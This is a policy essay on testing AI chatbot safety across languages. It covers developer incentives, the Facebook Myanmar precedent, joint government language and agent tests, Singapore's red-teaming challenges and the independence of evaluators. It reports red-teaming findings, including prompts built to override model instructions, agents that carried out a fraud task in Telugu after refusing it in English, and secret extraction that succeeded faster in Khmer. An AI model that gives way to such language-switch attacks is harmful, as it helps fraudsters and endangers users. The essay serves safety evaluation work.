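System cards are one place where follow-through would show. Anthropic's safety tests covered seven languages in April 2026, two months after the summit, and seven again in September. The company may have done work that it hasn't published, and seven months is not long for a large organization to change its routines. But in the earlier worked example, four part-time speakers of each language could write and grade a test for ten languages in six weeks, so a developer that wanted to add Bengali and Swahili by September had enough time.

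### What outside testers find

Outsiders who test the same models in languages that the developers leave out find failures, though not always where they expect them. A recent audit gave leading models harmful requests in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Niger. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was less safe in Hausa than in English, while Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa.

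Claude may refuse more often in Hausa because it understands requests poorly and declines when in doubt. If so, it would also refuse to answer a nurse's legitimate question about a drug overdose. Anthropic's test with harmless requests would catch this in Hindi or Arabic, but it doesn't include Hausa. Auditors would need a set of harmless Hausa requests to tell whether the refusals come from good judgement or confusion.

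Failure rates in such audits are also much higher than ordinary users would meet, because the testers choose difficult prompts. A small team can't cover many subjects, and a few dozen prompts on fraud or weapons don't test a model's pregnancy advice.

The Hausa results still fit the wider evidence. Neuwinger and colleagues also found one model that did worse in translation and another that did worse in English. So nobody can assume that a model will be less safe in a poorer country's language, or that a developer with a good record in one language will have a good record in another. Someone has to test each model in each language, and again when the model changes.

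Outside evaluators usually can't keep up with the pace of model releases. Anthropic alone published system cards in April, July, September and November of 2026. By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released successors to the models in the Hausa audit, so its findings may no longer hold for the models that Hausa speakers use. Developers have each model before its release, so they are best placed to do the routine checking.

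### Why a developer might not bother

A developer has little commercial reason to find failures that hurt people in countries where it earns little. Suppose two million people use a chatbot in some language and one in a hundred of them pays $5 a month, so the developer earns $1.2 million a year from them. If a scandal over dangerous medical answers drove away a tenth of the paying users, the developer would lose $120,000 a year. Testing costs about $4,800 per language in the previous section's worked example, so it would be worth buying if it had a better than one-in-25 chance of preventing the scandal.

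But after finding a failure, the developer has to fix it and check that the fix hasn't made the model worse elsewhere. If that takes three engineers two months, at $300,000 a year each, it costs $150,000, which is more than the scandal would. A developer that counted only revenue would leave the failure alone, and if it expected to do so, it would have no reason to look. It might even prefer not to look, since a test result on file would prove that it had known about the failure.

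All these figures are guesses, and a fix for one language may also help related ones, which would make it better value. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. With a hundred times the revenue at stake, the same fix would easily pay for itself.

Developers have reasons besides revenue to test in many languages. Many people at these companies care about safety for its own sake, and Anthropic tests in Hindi and Arabic although no law requires it to. Developers also have a selfish reason to test rare languages for some dangers. If a model will explain how to make a weapon when asked in a rare language, people in rich countries can use a translation program to get the same answer. The harm could then happen anywhere, including in the developer's home country.

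Developers therefore have the least incentive to test for harms that stay local. Bad advice about labour pains in a Kenyan language, or a convincing rumour about one of Kenya's ethnic groups, hurts Kenyans, but few people outside the country would hear of it. If developers neglect anything for commercial reasons, it is likely to be failures of this kind.

### The precedent of social media

Social media companies have faced almost the same choice. They too had users in many languages and could hire native speakers cheaply, in their case as moderators who remove posts that break the rules.

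#### Myanmar

Facebook had about 18 million users in Myanmar by 2018. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing problem posts for the company in early 2015 could speak Burmese. In August 2017 the army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. In 2018 UN investigators described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hatred.

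After the criticism, Facebook quickly hired more Burmese-speaking reviewers. It had more than 60 by June 2018 and promised at least 100 by the end of the year. At an assumed $1,000 a month each, 100 reviewers would cost $1.2 million a year, and Facebook made a profit of $22 billion in 2018. The company could have afforded them in 2015, but there was less international attention then.

#### Ethiopia and the leaked figures

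In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked thousands of internal documents. The Verge used them to report that Facebook had put Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan among the countries at highest risk of violence, yet had no software to detect misinformation in any of them. Ethiopia was in a civil war at the time.

The New York Times reported from the same documents that Facebook gave the United States 87 per cent of its budget for time spent on classifying misinformation and the rest of the world 13 per cent, although North Americans made up only about 10 per cent of its daily users. That is roughly 60 times as much for each American user as for each user elsewhere. Facebook objected that the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. Counting them would narrow the gap, but it would take a very large number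 of them to close it.

Revenue explains much of the 60-fold difference in spending. In the last three months of 2020, Facebook earned about $54 per user in the United States and Canada and about $3 per user in the region that includes Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, an 18-fold difference. The rest may reflect politics, since American politicians had spent four years attacking Facebook over false stories in the 2016 election and could summon its chief executive to hearings.

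YouTube had the same problem as Facebook. In 2024, Hellina Nigatu and Deborah Raji published a study of harmful content on YouTube in languages with little digital text. Its title quotes a user who searched for a religious song in Amharic, the most widely used language in Ethiopia, and "got sexual content instead".

#### How far the comparison goes

Two differences from social media companies should make AI developers do better. Moderation costs rise with every post, so Facebook needed more Burmese speakers each year as more people joined, but a developer can write a safety test once and run it on each new model. Facebook could also say that other people had written the posts, but a developer can less easily disown a chatbot's answer, because the answer is its own product.

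However, conversations with a chatbot are private, while Facebook posts are visible to other users, journalists and researchers. That visibility let Reuters collect more than 1,000 examples of abuse from Myanmar. If a model gives thousands of Hausa speakers bad medical advice, each of them sees only one answer and may never realize it was wrong. Public anger made Facebook hire Burmese speakers, and it is less likely to build up over failures that nobody else can see.

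## What have government testers produced so far?

State evaluators could look for failures that companies have little reason to find. Most of the published work comes from joint model testing by members of the International Network and from red-teaming events that Singapore has run for Asian countries.

### The joint language test

Nine of the Network's ten members took part in its joint language test: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore and Japan led it. The Network's summary, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, came out in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

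The testers began with 699 existing prompts, of which 400 came from the industry consortium MLCommons, 251 from Meta and 48 from a Japanese research institute. Most were requests for help with violent crime, other crime, or violations of privacy or intellectual property. Meta's prompts were designed to make a model ignore its instructions. Translators and software turned the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, though some languages got only part of the set.

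Singapore gave the prompts to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run. An AI judge marked each answer acceptable or unacceptable and recorded whether the model had refused. Speakers of each language then reviewed the answers and overruled the AI judge where they disagreed. The job is almost the same size as the earlier worked example, which contractors could do for about $48,000.

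On average, the graders accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues call them Model A and Model B without revealing which is which. Both models stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English results in every language. The models did worst on prompts that tried to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably.

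The models were sometimes safer in another language than in English. On privacy, Model A did about 8 points worse in English than in its best non-English language, and Model B about 14 points worse. Japanese, which has plenty of digital text, was among the weakest languages for Meta's prompts.

Some of the good marks mean little, because the Telugu grader accepted many answers only for being irrelevant to the question. The grader thought a model with such poor Telugu should usually have said it didn't understand. One model answered more than three quarters of the Telugu prompts in English.

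#### Where people overruled the AI judge

The test also measured how often the AI judge was wrong, which matters for the price of testing.

| Language | Who graded it | Answers on which the AI judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% |
| French | France | 8.3% |
| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% |
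| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less |
| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less |
| Swahili | Kenya | 5% or less |

The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The AI judge often accepted these answers because of the warning.

Human graders on Japan's team found 111 of 800 Japanese answers to the MLCommons prompts unacceptable. The AI judge had accepted 59 of those 111, and it never rejected an answer that the human graders accepted.

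These errors undermine the cheapest plan in the earlier cost estimate, in which speakers re-graded only a tenth of the answers. Re-grading a sample would show that the judge was too lenient, but to find the individual failures, speakers would have to read every answer it had accepted, which in the Japanese case was 748 of 800. Grading would then cost nearly as much as it did without the judge, about $28,000 in the worked example. A developer could still easily afford that, and newer models may be better judges than one chosen before February 2025.

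The low Swahili figure is harder to interpret because, according to Japan's team, graders could see the AI judge's verdict while they worked. The judge may have been good at Swahili, or graders may have tended to go along with it.

#### Limits

Each language's results come from a single run, although trial runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin were consistent. Most languages had few graders, and Telugu and Farsi had one each. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading, so having more graders didn't remove the uncertainty. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

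The Network offered findings and a method, but it also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model was safe or fit for release.

### Kenya's chapter

Vij and colleagues credit the chapter on Swahili to "Kenya AISI". This is good evidence that Kenya has people who test models for the government, though it doesn't prove there is a dedicated institute.

The Kenyan team reported that some answers mixed Swahili with English or were entirely in English. The models sometimes misread the question, repeated it or answered a different one. In some answers, they gave part of a harmful instruction and then said it was illegal. The team also found plain mistakes by the AI judge. For example, it recorded an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a non-refusal.

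Any careful Swahili speaker could have made these observations, whether in Nairobi, Dar es Salaam or London. The Kenyan chapter doesn't report how many answers had each fault, a number a developer would probably have asked its contractors for.

One observation did call for a public body. A model answered a prompt about sensitive legal cases with publicly available information, and the Kenyan team asked where the threshold for protecting sensitive data should lie, but did not answer the question. Whether a chatbot may repeat the details of someone's court case depends partly on Kenyan law, and Kenya's data protection commissioner could give an official view. The chapter's findings are therefore useful, but they do not include the kind of judgement that a contractor could not have supplied.

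The test's design gave Kenya few chances to do more. Many of the prompts on private information concerned people in Japan, and the translators had instructions to leave names unchanged. One prompt was about DNA testing a lock of hair from a man with a Japanese name and address. A Kenyan official has no special authority on that subject. Prompts about Kenyan land disputes or election rumours would have made better use of a Kenyan public body.

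### Speakers who live abroad

Canada's institute graded three languages, each spoken mostly outside Canada. Telugu is the main language of two states in southern India, but India is not in the Network, so one native speaker working with the Canadian institute corrected the machine translations and graded the answers. Australia did the same for Mandarin.

Emigrants, like contractors, can thus substitute for testers in a developing country. Rich countries' state evaluators can also hire outside firms. Australia used a national science agency, a university institute and several private research groups for its share of the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

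These speakers' work was at least as informative as Kenya's. Canada's Farsi grader compared 496 answers with their English counterparts and found 21 cases in which only the English answer was acceptable. In one, the user asked what to do about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns. The English answer advised avoiding the neighbour and calling the authorities, while the Farsi answer suggested talking to the neighbour. The grader also found that the AI judge could mark the same story differently when the hero had an Afghan name instead of a Western one.

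The Cantonese chapter is the best evidence of the problems with grading answers abroad. The translator wrote for readers in Hong Kong, but the grader judged the answers by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts no longer tested what they were meant to test. One asked for help getting round the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was no longer improper there. The Canadian team asked the Network to take each region's law and culture into account in its next test set.

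Such mistakes make emigrants less useful as substitute testers, but not useless. They can tell as well as anyone that an answer is gibberish or contains instructions for a crime, but they are less reliable on current slang, recent events and local law. A foreign institute also has no authority to decide what counts as harm in Hong Kong or Hyderabad.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Singapore instead invited people from other countries to attack the models. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecoms, ran the first challenge in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. According to IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries took part in person and 308 people took part online. Most of the nine countries (China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and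 Vietnam) were developing countries outside the Network.

The event tested models for stereotypes. Beforehand, experts from each country met online to decide which kinds of bias mattered most there. The Indian experts added caste to the list, and the South Koreans added physical appearance. Participants then questioned four models in English and their own languages: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which comes from AI Singapore, a Singaporean government programme. They had to behave like ordinary users and scored points for finding many harmful answers, covering several kinds of bias and using few prompts.

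According to IMDA's summary, they collected 1,335 biased answers in half a day, 86.1 per cent of them with a single prompt. Flattering questions, such as which Chinese city is the richest, worked particularly well. One model suggested that people from lower castes in India should do manual work.

Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4 per cent of the biased answers. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but the evidence is weak because the summary does not give the number of attempts in each language. Participants who wrote mostly in Thai would find most of the model's failures in Thai. Participants from some countries found it easier to get harmful answers in English.

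This challenge came closer to producing judgements than the joint language test did. Experts decided what would count as bias in their own country before testing began, and IMDA advised organisers to consult locally on where to set the threshold for harm. But most of these experts were academics. India's partner was the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and South Korea's was the technology company Naver. Japan's six participants came from two universities, a research centre, an industry association and its AI safety institute, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). A developer could also hire sociology professors, though it might struggle to get institutions from nine countries to endorse the results.

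Checking the answers took a lot of time because graders had to be good at both English and the regional language. IMDA said it would look for ways to automate the checking, which is also what makes testing cheap for developers.

#### The second challenge

The second challenge, in January 2026, brought together more than 80 people from 14 countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) lists a ministry from Laos and a regulator from Brunei as partners, and Cambodia, Myanmar and the Philippines also joined. These governments got staff or researchers into international testing without a safety institute or a seat in the Network.

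Participants tried to extract secret information from mock applications built for the event. They tended to succeed faster in languages for which nobody had tuned the applications. One person needed more than an hour in English but succeeded at once in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, though that comparison covers only one person and one application. Because the applications were mock-ups, no company had a product to fix. Google and AI Singapore supported the event as developers.

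### The agent test

The Network's next joint exercise tested agents, AI models that carry out tasks using software tools such as email or a payment system. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages. An agent passed if it refused a harmful task or safely completed a harmless one.

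Pass rates were much lower than in the earlier test, averaging about 46 per cent for the larger model and 23 per cent for the smaller. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it couldn't use the tools, which happened often.

Kenya contributed more this time. Its team wrote ten new fraud tasks, some of them involving Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, and its mobile payment service M-Pesa. The other participants translated and used these tasks too. In one, the user asked the agent to impersonate the phone company and deceive a customer. Telugu speakers in Canada found that both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu, an Indian language.

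These tasks didn't require a government, since millions of Kenyans use M-Pesa and could describe how fraudsters exploit it. Seah and colleagues don't mention using police reports or complaints to the central bank, which a public body could have drawn on but a contractor would not normally see. Others could also adapt the local details. Singapore, which graded the Hindi version, replaced Safaricom with the Indian company Airtel.

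Kenya's Swahili chapter was also stronger. It gives pass rates for each kind of risk and describes how the safer agent agreed to share patients' records "for research purposes" without checking who would receive them. AI judges disagreed with Kenya's graders on 39.6 per cent of the tasks, up from 5 per cent or less in the first test. The tasks were harder and the models were different, but the organisers had also begun to keep the AI judges' verdicts off the graders' main sheets, so some of the earlier agreement may have come from graders following the judges.

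Kenya got something in return for its work. Its staff helped to analyse a second part of the exercise, unrelated to Swahili, in which Britain, the EU and Australia tested how well agents could solve hacking problems. This is the sort of experience that the hoped-for bargain would bring, but it is the only clear example in these exercises, and a member of the Network might have had the same opportunity without contributing a language.

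### India's output

India's testing in these exercises came from a university, IIT Madras, which was the Indian partner in both Singapore challenges and covered only Hindi and English in the first. When IMDA published the results in early 2025, the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission was looking to run a similar exercise in more of the country's languages and regions. That would be valuable because neither Canada's Telugu speaker nor Singapore's Hindi graders could cover India's regional differences.

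India's AI Safety Institute has no chapter in either of the Network's reports. Other countries' institutes have done the Network's work in Indian languages, though India's may have tested models separately.

### Did developers learn anything?

Vij and colleagues concede that some of their findings may already be "known" issues among developers, and argue that the value lies in detailed examples across ten languages. That seems right. All the prompts in the joint language test came from existing sets, one of them Meta's own, and Google and Mistral could have run the same test on their models before release. People could already download the models by the time the Network published its results. Because the scores are anonymous, a Kenyan official could not use them to ask Google about Gemma's Swahili.

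The details are more likely to have been new to developers. A developer probably did not know that both agents would carry out a Kenyan phone scam in Telugu, or which stereotypes a model repeats about people from Shanghai. Even the general figures on AI judges could be useful to companies that rely on such judges for grading.

We have no evidence that any of this changed a model. According to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* (2025), IMDA meant its report to draw developers' attention to their blind spots. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), co-written by organisers of the challenge, presents new benchmarks as the challenge's practical result and mentions no change to a model. Developers rarely explain why a new model behaves differently, so one may have used the data without saying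 so. They also had no obligation to respond. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that governments recognise the need for AI in local languages but do not require developers to provide it.

The clearest case of a company learning from government testing is Thailand's Kasikornbank. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) recounts how the bank's technology arm entered a chatbot, meant only to explain staff benefits, in a testing programme run by Singapore. When testers asked it in Thai about the stock market, it named particular shares in a way that employees could take as investment advice. IMDA's officials said the bank had expected a routine check and got a wake-up call. Unlike Google or Mistral in the joint language test, the bank had asked for the test, and the failure was in a product it controlled.

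## Does it matter who hires the tester?

Kasikornbank listened to its testers because it had asked for the test and could fix the chatbot. A developer that hires contractors is in the same position, so who hires the tester matters little for the findings, as long as the developer wants to know about problems. It matters much more to an outsider, such as a health ministry choosing a chatbot for its clinics, because the outsider has to decide whether to believe the results.

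### What the client controls

Suppose a data-work company in Nairobi tests a model in Swahili for a developer. The developer chooses the subjects. If it requests only tests on weapons and fraud, the testers won't ask the model about pregnancy, even if they think pregnancy matters more. The developer owns the results, and the contract can forbid the testers to discuss them. The public may see a full account, a single average across many languages, or nothing. The developer also decides whether to hire the company again.

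This problem remains even when the testers are skilled and honest. Suppose the contract does cover pregnancy, and the testers find 40 dangerous answers. The developer fixes 30 of them and announces that its model performs well in Swahili. The ministry can't learn about the other ten.

According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the leading AI companies also largely control what gets tested, who does the testing and what the public learns. The paper cites cases in which developers kept details of a model from outside evaluators or gave them very little time. The work of ordinary contractors is even less visible. The public knows what Outlier and Scale AI told their freelancers because somebody leaked the documents.

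Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards in Swahili would help a fraudster. But a developer could publish the failure rate in Swahili and the subjects it tested without revealing the prompts.

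A developer that wants to find failures will rehire testers who find many, but one that wants a certificate to show to ministries has a reason to rehire testers who find few. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

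### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether this temptation changes what testers report comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution every year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, whose reports went to the state's pollution regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly assign 233 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and leave 240 in the old one.

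The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common pool, instead of whatever the plant agreed to pay.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the pollution again, for a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
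- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot in the air), while re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

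The new system cut these false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Average pollution at the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the fall at 28 per cent in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant could neither choose nor pay them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. Nine firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at plants in the new system.

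The result for pollution is less certain than the result for honesty, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. When the regulator acted against plants at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for plants just above the limit. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because they went to a regulator that could impose these penalties.

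The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. A common pool without random assignment might have achieved little, because plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor.

Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither plants nor officials could choose them. India's 2025 national rules on environmental audits are looser. They forbid auditors to have financial ties to the industries they audit, but still let a plant hire its own auditor and leave payment to future guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

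### From factories to chatbots

A firm that certified chatbots for developers would face the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors, since a strict firm would lose customers to a lenient one. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence about such assurances, but it is poor evidence about what red-teaming contractors find, because they report to the developer, which has paid to find failures and gains nothing from false passes.

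Re-checking would be easier for AI than it was for factories, because a second team could send the same prompts to the same model without leaving its office. The ten-language test in the earlier worked example cost $48,000, so repeating a fifth of it would add $9,600. But the second team would need access to the exact version of the model that the first team tested, before the developer replaced it.

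Judging the results would be harder than in Gujarat, where auditors compared a reading with a numerical limit and two competent engineers should get about the same number. In the fact-checking study described earlier, two people who know India well disagreed about which chatbot answers broke the rules. An accuracy bonus would therefore penalise an honest tester who saw harm where the re-checker did not, and testers might learn to guess what the re-checker would decide. The method would work better for plain mistakes, such as the wrong time for a dose of medicine, than for insults or political rumours.

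Random assignment also needs several testers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. For Hausa or Quechua, there may be two or three groups that can test a model's safeguards, and only a handful of developers to test. A regulator could still rotate the groups, but a developer would soon know all of them. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn how a client works, as an evaluator inside an AI company surely would.

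A small market might have one advantage, because well-known evaluators have reputations to lose, whereas Gujarat's auditors were mostly obscure. But the credit rating agencies were few and famous, and that did not keep their ratings honest.

### The case for outside evaluation

The arguments for independent testing of AI closely follow the lesson of Gujarat. After the New Delhi summit, Aliya Bhatia and three other researchers wrote in Tech Policy Press that multilingual evaluation should be done independently of AI companies. Some companies already give outside researchers special access to their models, but Bhatia and her colleagues object that these schemes let companies choose their own evaluators. This matters even when a company is honest. If its staff worry mostly about weapons, they will tend to pick researchers with the same concern, and nobody will test how the model answers questions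 about tuberculosis in Hindi.

Researchers who don't get into such a scheme can test a model as ordinary customers, but the developer may close their accounts, because someone who sends 700 harmful requests in Hausa looks like a criminal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Longpre and others for a "safe harbor" that would protect evaluators. Bhatia and her colleagues want similar protection for good-faith research. They also want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities they consult what they changed.

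Developers accepted part of this case in the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to put evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said at the same time that pooled or government funding would be better. In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models and will publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

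Control over publication remains in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear that findings might reveal trade secrets. Some review before publication is hard to avoid when evaluators see confidential material. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly strict review could delay disclosures or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. It recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and that their pay never depend on the outcome.

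Kalkar and colleagues propose something close to the Gujarat system. The law would require companies to pay into a fund, and an administrator independent of both the companies and the evaluators would choose and pay the evaluator. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in more work for independent evaluators, but the proposal draws on working examples. American public companies must already pay a fee to fund the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that help fund the review of their medicines.

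Some American states are moving partway toward independent testing. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to be audited every year by people financially independent of them. California will certify evaluators but won't require any company to use one.

The Illinois audits cover catastrophic risks, and METR and Accenture's role is to examine the dangers of the most powerful models. None of this requires anyone to check a chatbot's pregnancy advice in Swahili. Kalkar and colleagues criticize this narrowness and want evaluators to test AI products where people use them, treating each result as valid only for the setting tested. A health ministry could learn more from such a test than from an excellent report on whether the same model can help build a weapon.

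### Are state evaluators independent?

A government usually needs a developer's goodwill to test a model before release, even though it doesn't need the developer to rehire it. Iyer reports fears that this could lead to "regulatory capture", in which a public body ends up serving the industry it is supposed to check. If the British institute embarrassed a developer, it might not see that developer's next model until its public release, so it faces pressure similar to that on an auditor who hopes for more work.

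Language testing is less exposed to this pressure, because a Kenyan institute could test a model in Swahili on the day it goes on sale without asking the developer for special access. By then, however, the developer has already decided that the model is safe enough to sell.

#### Who ran Kenya's tests

Testing independently also means running the model yourself. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of the Network's joint exercises. Singapore ran the language tests on its own platform and wrote the guide for grading the answers. It did the same for the fraud and privacy part of the agent test. Kenya did grading and writing, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in either exercise. They rated Kenya's independence as "none" in the language test and "minimal" in the agent test.

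Poverty doesn't fully explain this, because they found no record of Canada running a model either. The two countries may have been happy to divide the work this way, and the reports may leave out some of what they did. Either way, nothing in the published record suggests that Kenya could repeat the test on a new version of a model without Singapore.

Adan and colleagues credit Kenya's institute with a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, which is better evidence of a standing testing body than the Network's own reports provide. As far as the public record shows, the institute has no computing power of its own, but the cost should not be an obstacle for tests of this size. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, needed only about 20 hours on high-end chips for a speech recognition study, and renting them for that long would cost perhaps $100.

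Singapore has a conflict of interest of its own. IMDA included SEA-LION in its first red-teaming challenge, so it had to judge a model from another government programme alongside models from foreign companies. Any government that builds its own AI models, as many hope to, will face the same problem.

#### Money, jobs and investment

There is little public evidence on how donors, job offers or the hope of investment affect state evaluators, so these risks have to be judged from the incentives.

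A poor country's institute may depend on aid or on free computing credits from AI companies. Adan and colleagues examined the credit schemes that African researchers use. None renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. An institute that relied on such credits would have to ask a developer for new ones each year to keep testing that developer's model.

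Staff are another weak point. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators who overlap with the companies' own staff and often share their views about AI risk. A Kenyan official with two years' experience of testing models in Swahili would be an obvious hire for a developer, at a salary no ministry could match. Even an honest official could be tempted to stay on good terms with a future employer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of interests and a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited. A waiting period would suit a large institute better than a small one, because an institute with five posts might not fill them if working there meant a year without an industry job afterwards.

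The hope of investment could be the strongest pressure. A government that wants a developer to build a data centre or open an office has a reason to keep an embarrassing report quiet, and it can silence its own institute more easily than a university. India's pollution regulators are a warning. According to Mongabay India, several state boards earn most from issuing permits to the industries they police. The national government has also relaxed several environmental rules to make business easier. Nearly half of the state boards' 11,562 posts were vacant in 2025.

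Being public bodies didn't protect these boards from conflicts of interest, but it did help outsiders find out about their problems. We know the vacancy figures because the government gave them to Parliament, and Gujarat has outside audits because a court decided that inspections had failed. No parliament can question a data-work company about its Swahili results, and the company's contract may forbid it to answer journalists. A state evaluator may be no more impartial than a contractor, but its failures are harder to keep secret in a country with a working parliament and courts.

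### Universities and non-profit groups

Testers outside government can also be independent. Adan and colleagues rated several African research projects the same way they rated Kenya's work for the Network, and the most independent projects involved no government evaluator.

| Project | What it tested | What the models ran on | Independence, as rated by Adan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, joint language test | Safety in Swahili | Singapore's platform | None |
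| Kenya, agent test | Fraud and data leaks in Swahili | Singapore's platform | Minimal |
| Uhura, by the research community Masakhane | Science questions and truthfulness in six African languages | OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, with free credits from OpenAI | Partial |
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | Chips paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti, by South African universities | The mood of tweets in five languages | University computers and paid cloud services | High |

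The ratings partly reflect how Adan and colleagues defined independence. They counted a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control but a company's credits as only partly so, and they treated the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. More importantly, the two projects with the highest ratings didn't check the safety of a big developer's chatbot. Researchers who measure the mood of South African tweets, for example, don't risk offending a company.

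Uhura is the closer comparison, and it shows how easily ties to companies develop. Masakhane's researchers designed the test and published it themselves, but OpenAI gave them free credits to test its models, and several people credited on the study worked for OpenAI. The results may be sound, but a health ministry using them to compare OpenAI's model with a competitor's would want to know about those ties first.

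Some useful criticism needs no access. In 2025 Kenyan researchers linked to a group called Qhala examined HealthBench, the medical test that OpenAI still uses in its system cards. According to Adan and colleagues, they faulted it for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. They worked from public documents and didn't need OpenAI's permission or money. They also proposed a better test based on clinical guidelines but did not build or run it.

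Universities aren't fully independent either. Many belong to the state or rely on it for funding, so a professor in a country whose government fears criticism may be no freer than an official. Others take money from AI companies. Still, a country can have several universities and civil society groups with different funders, and a developer or minister who wanted to suppress a finding would have to persuade all of them, whereas persuading a single national institute might be enough if it were the only tester.

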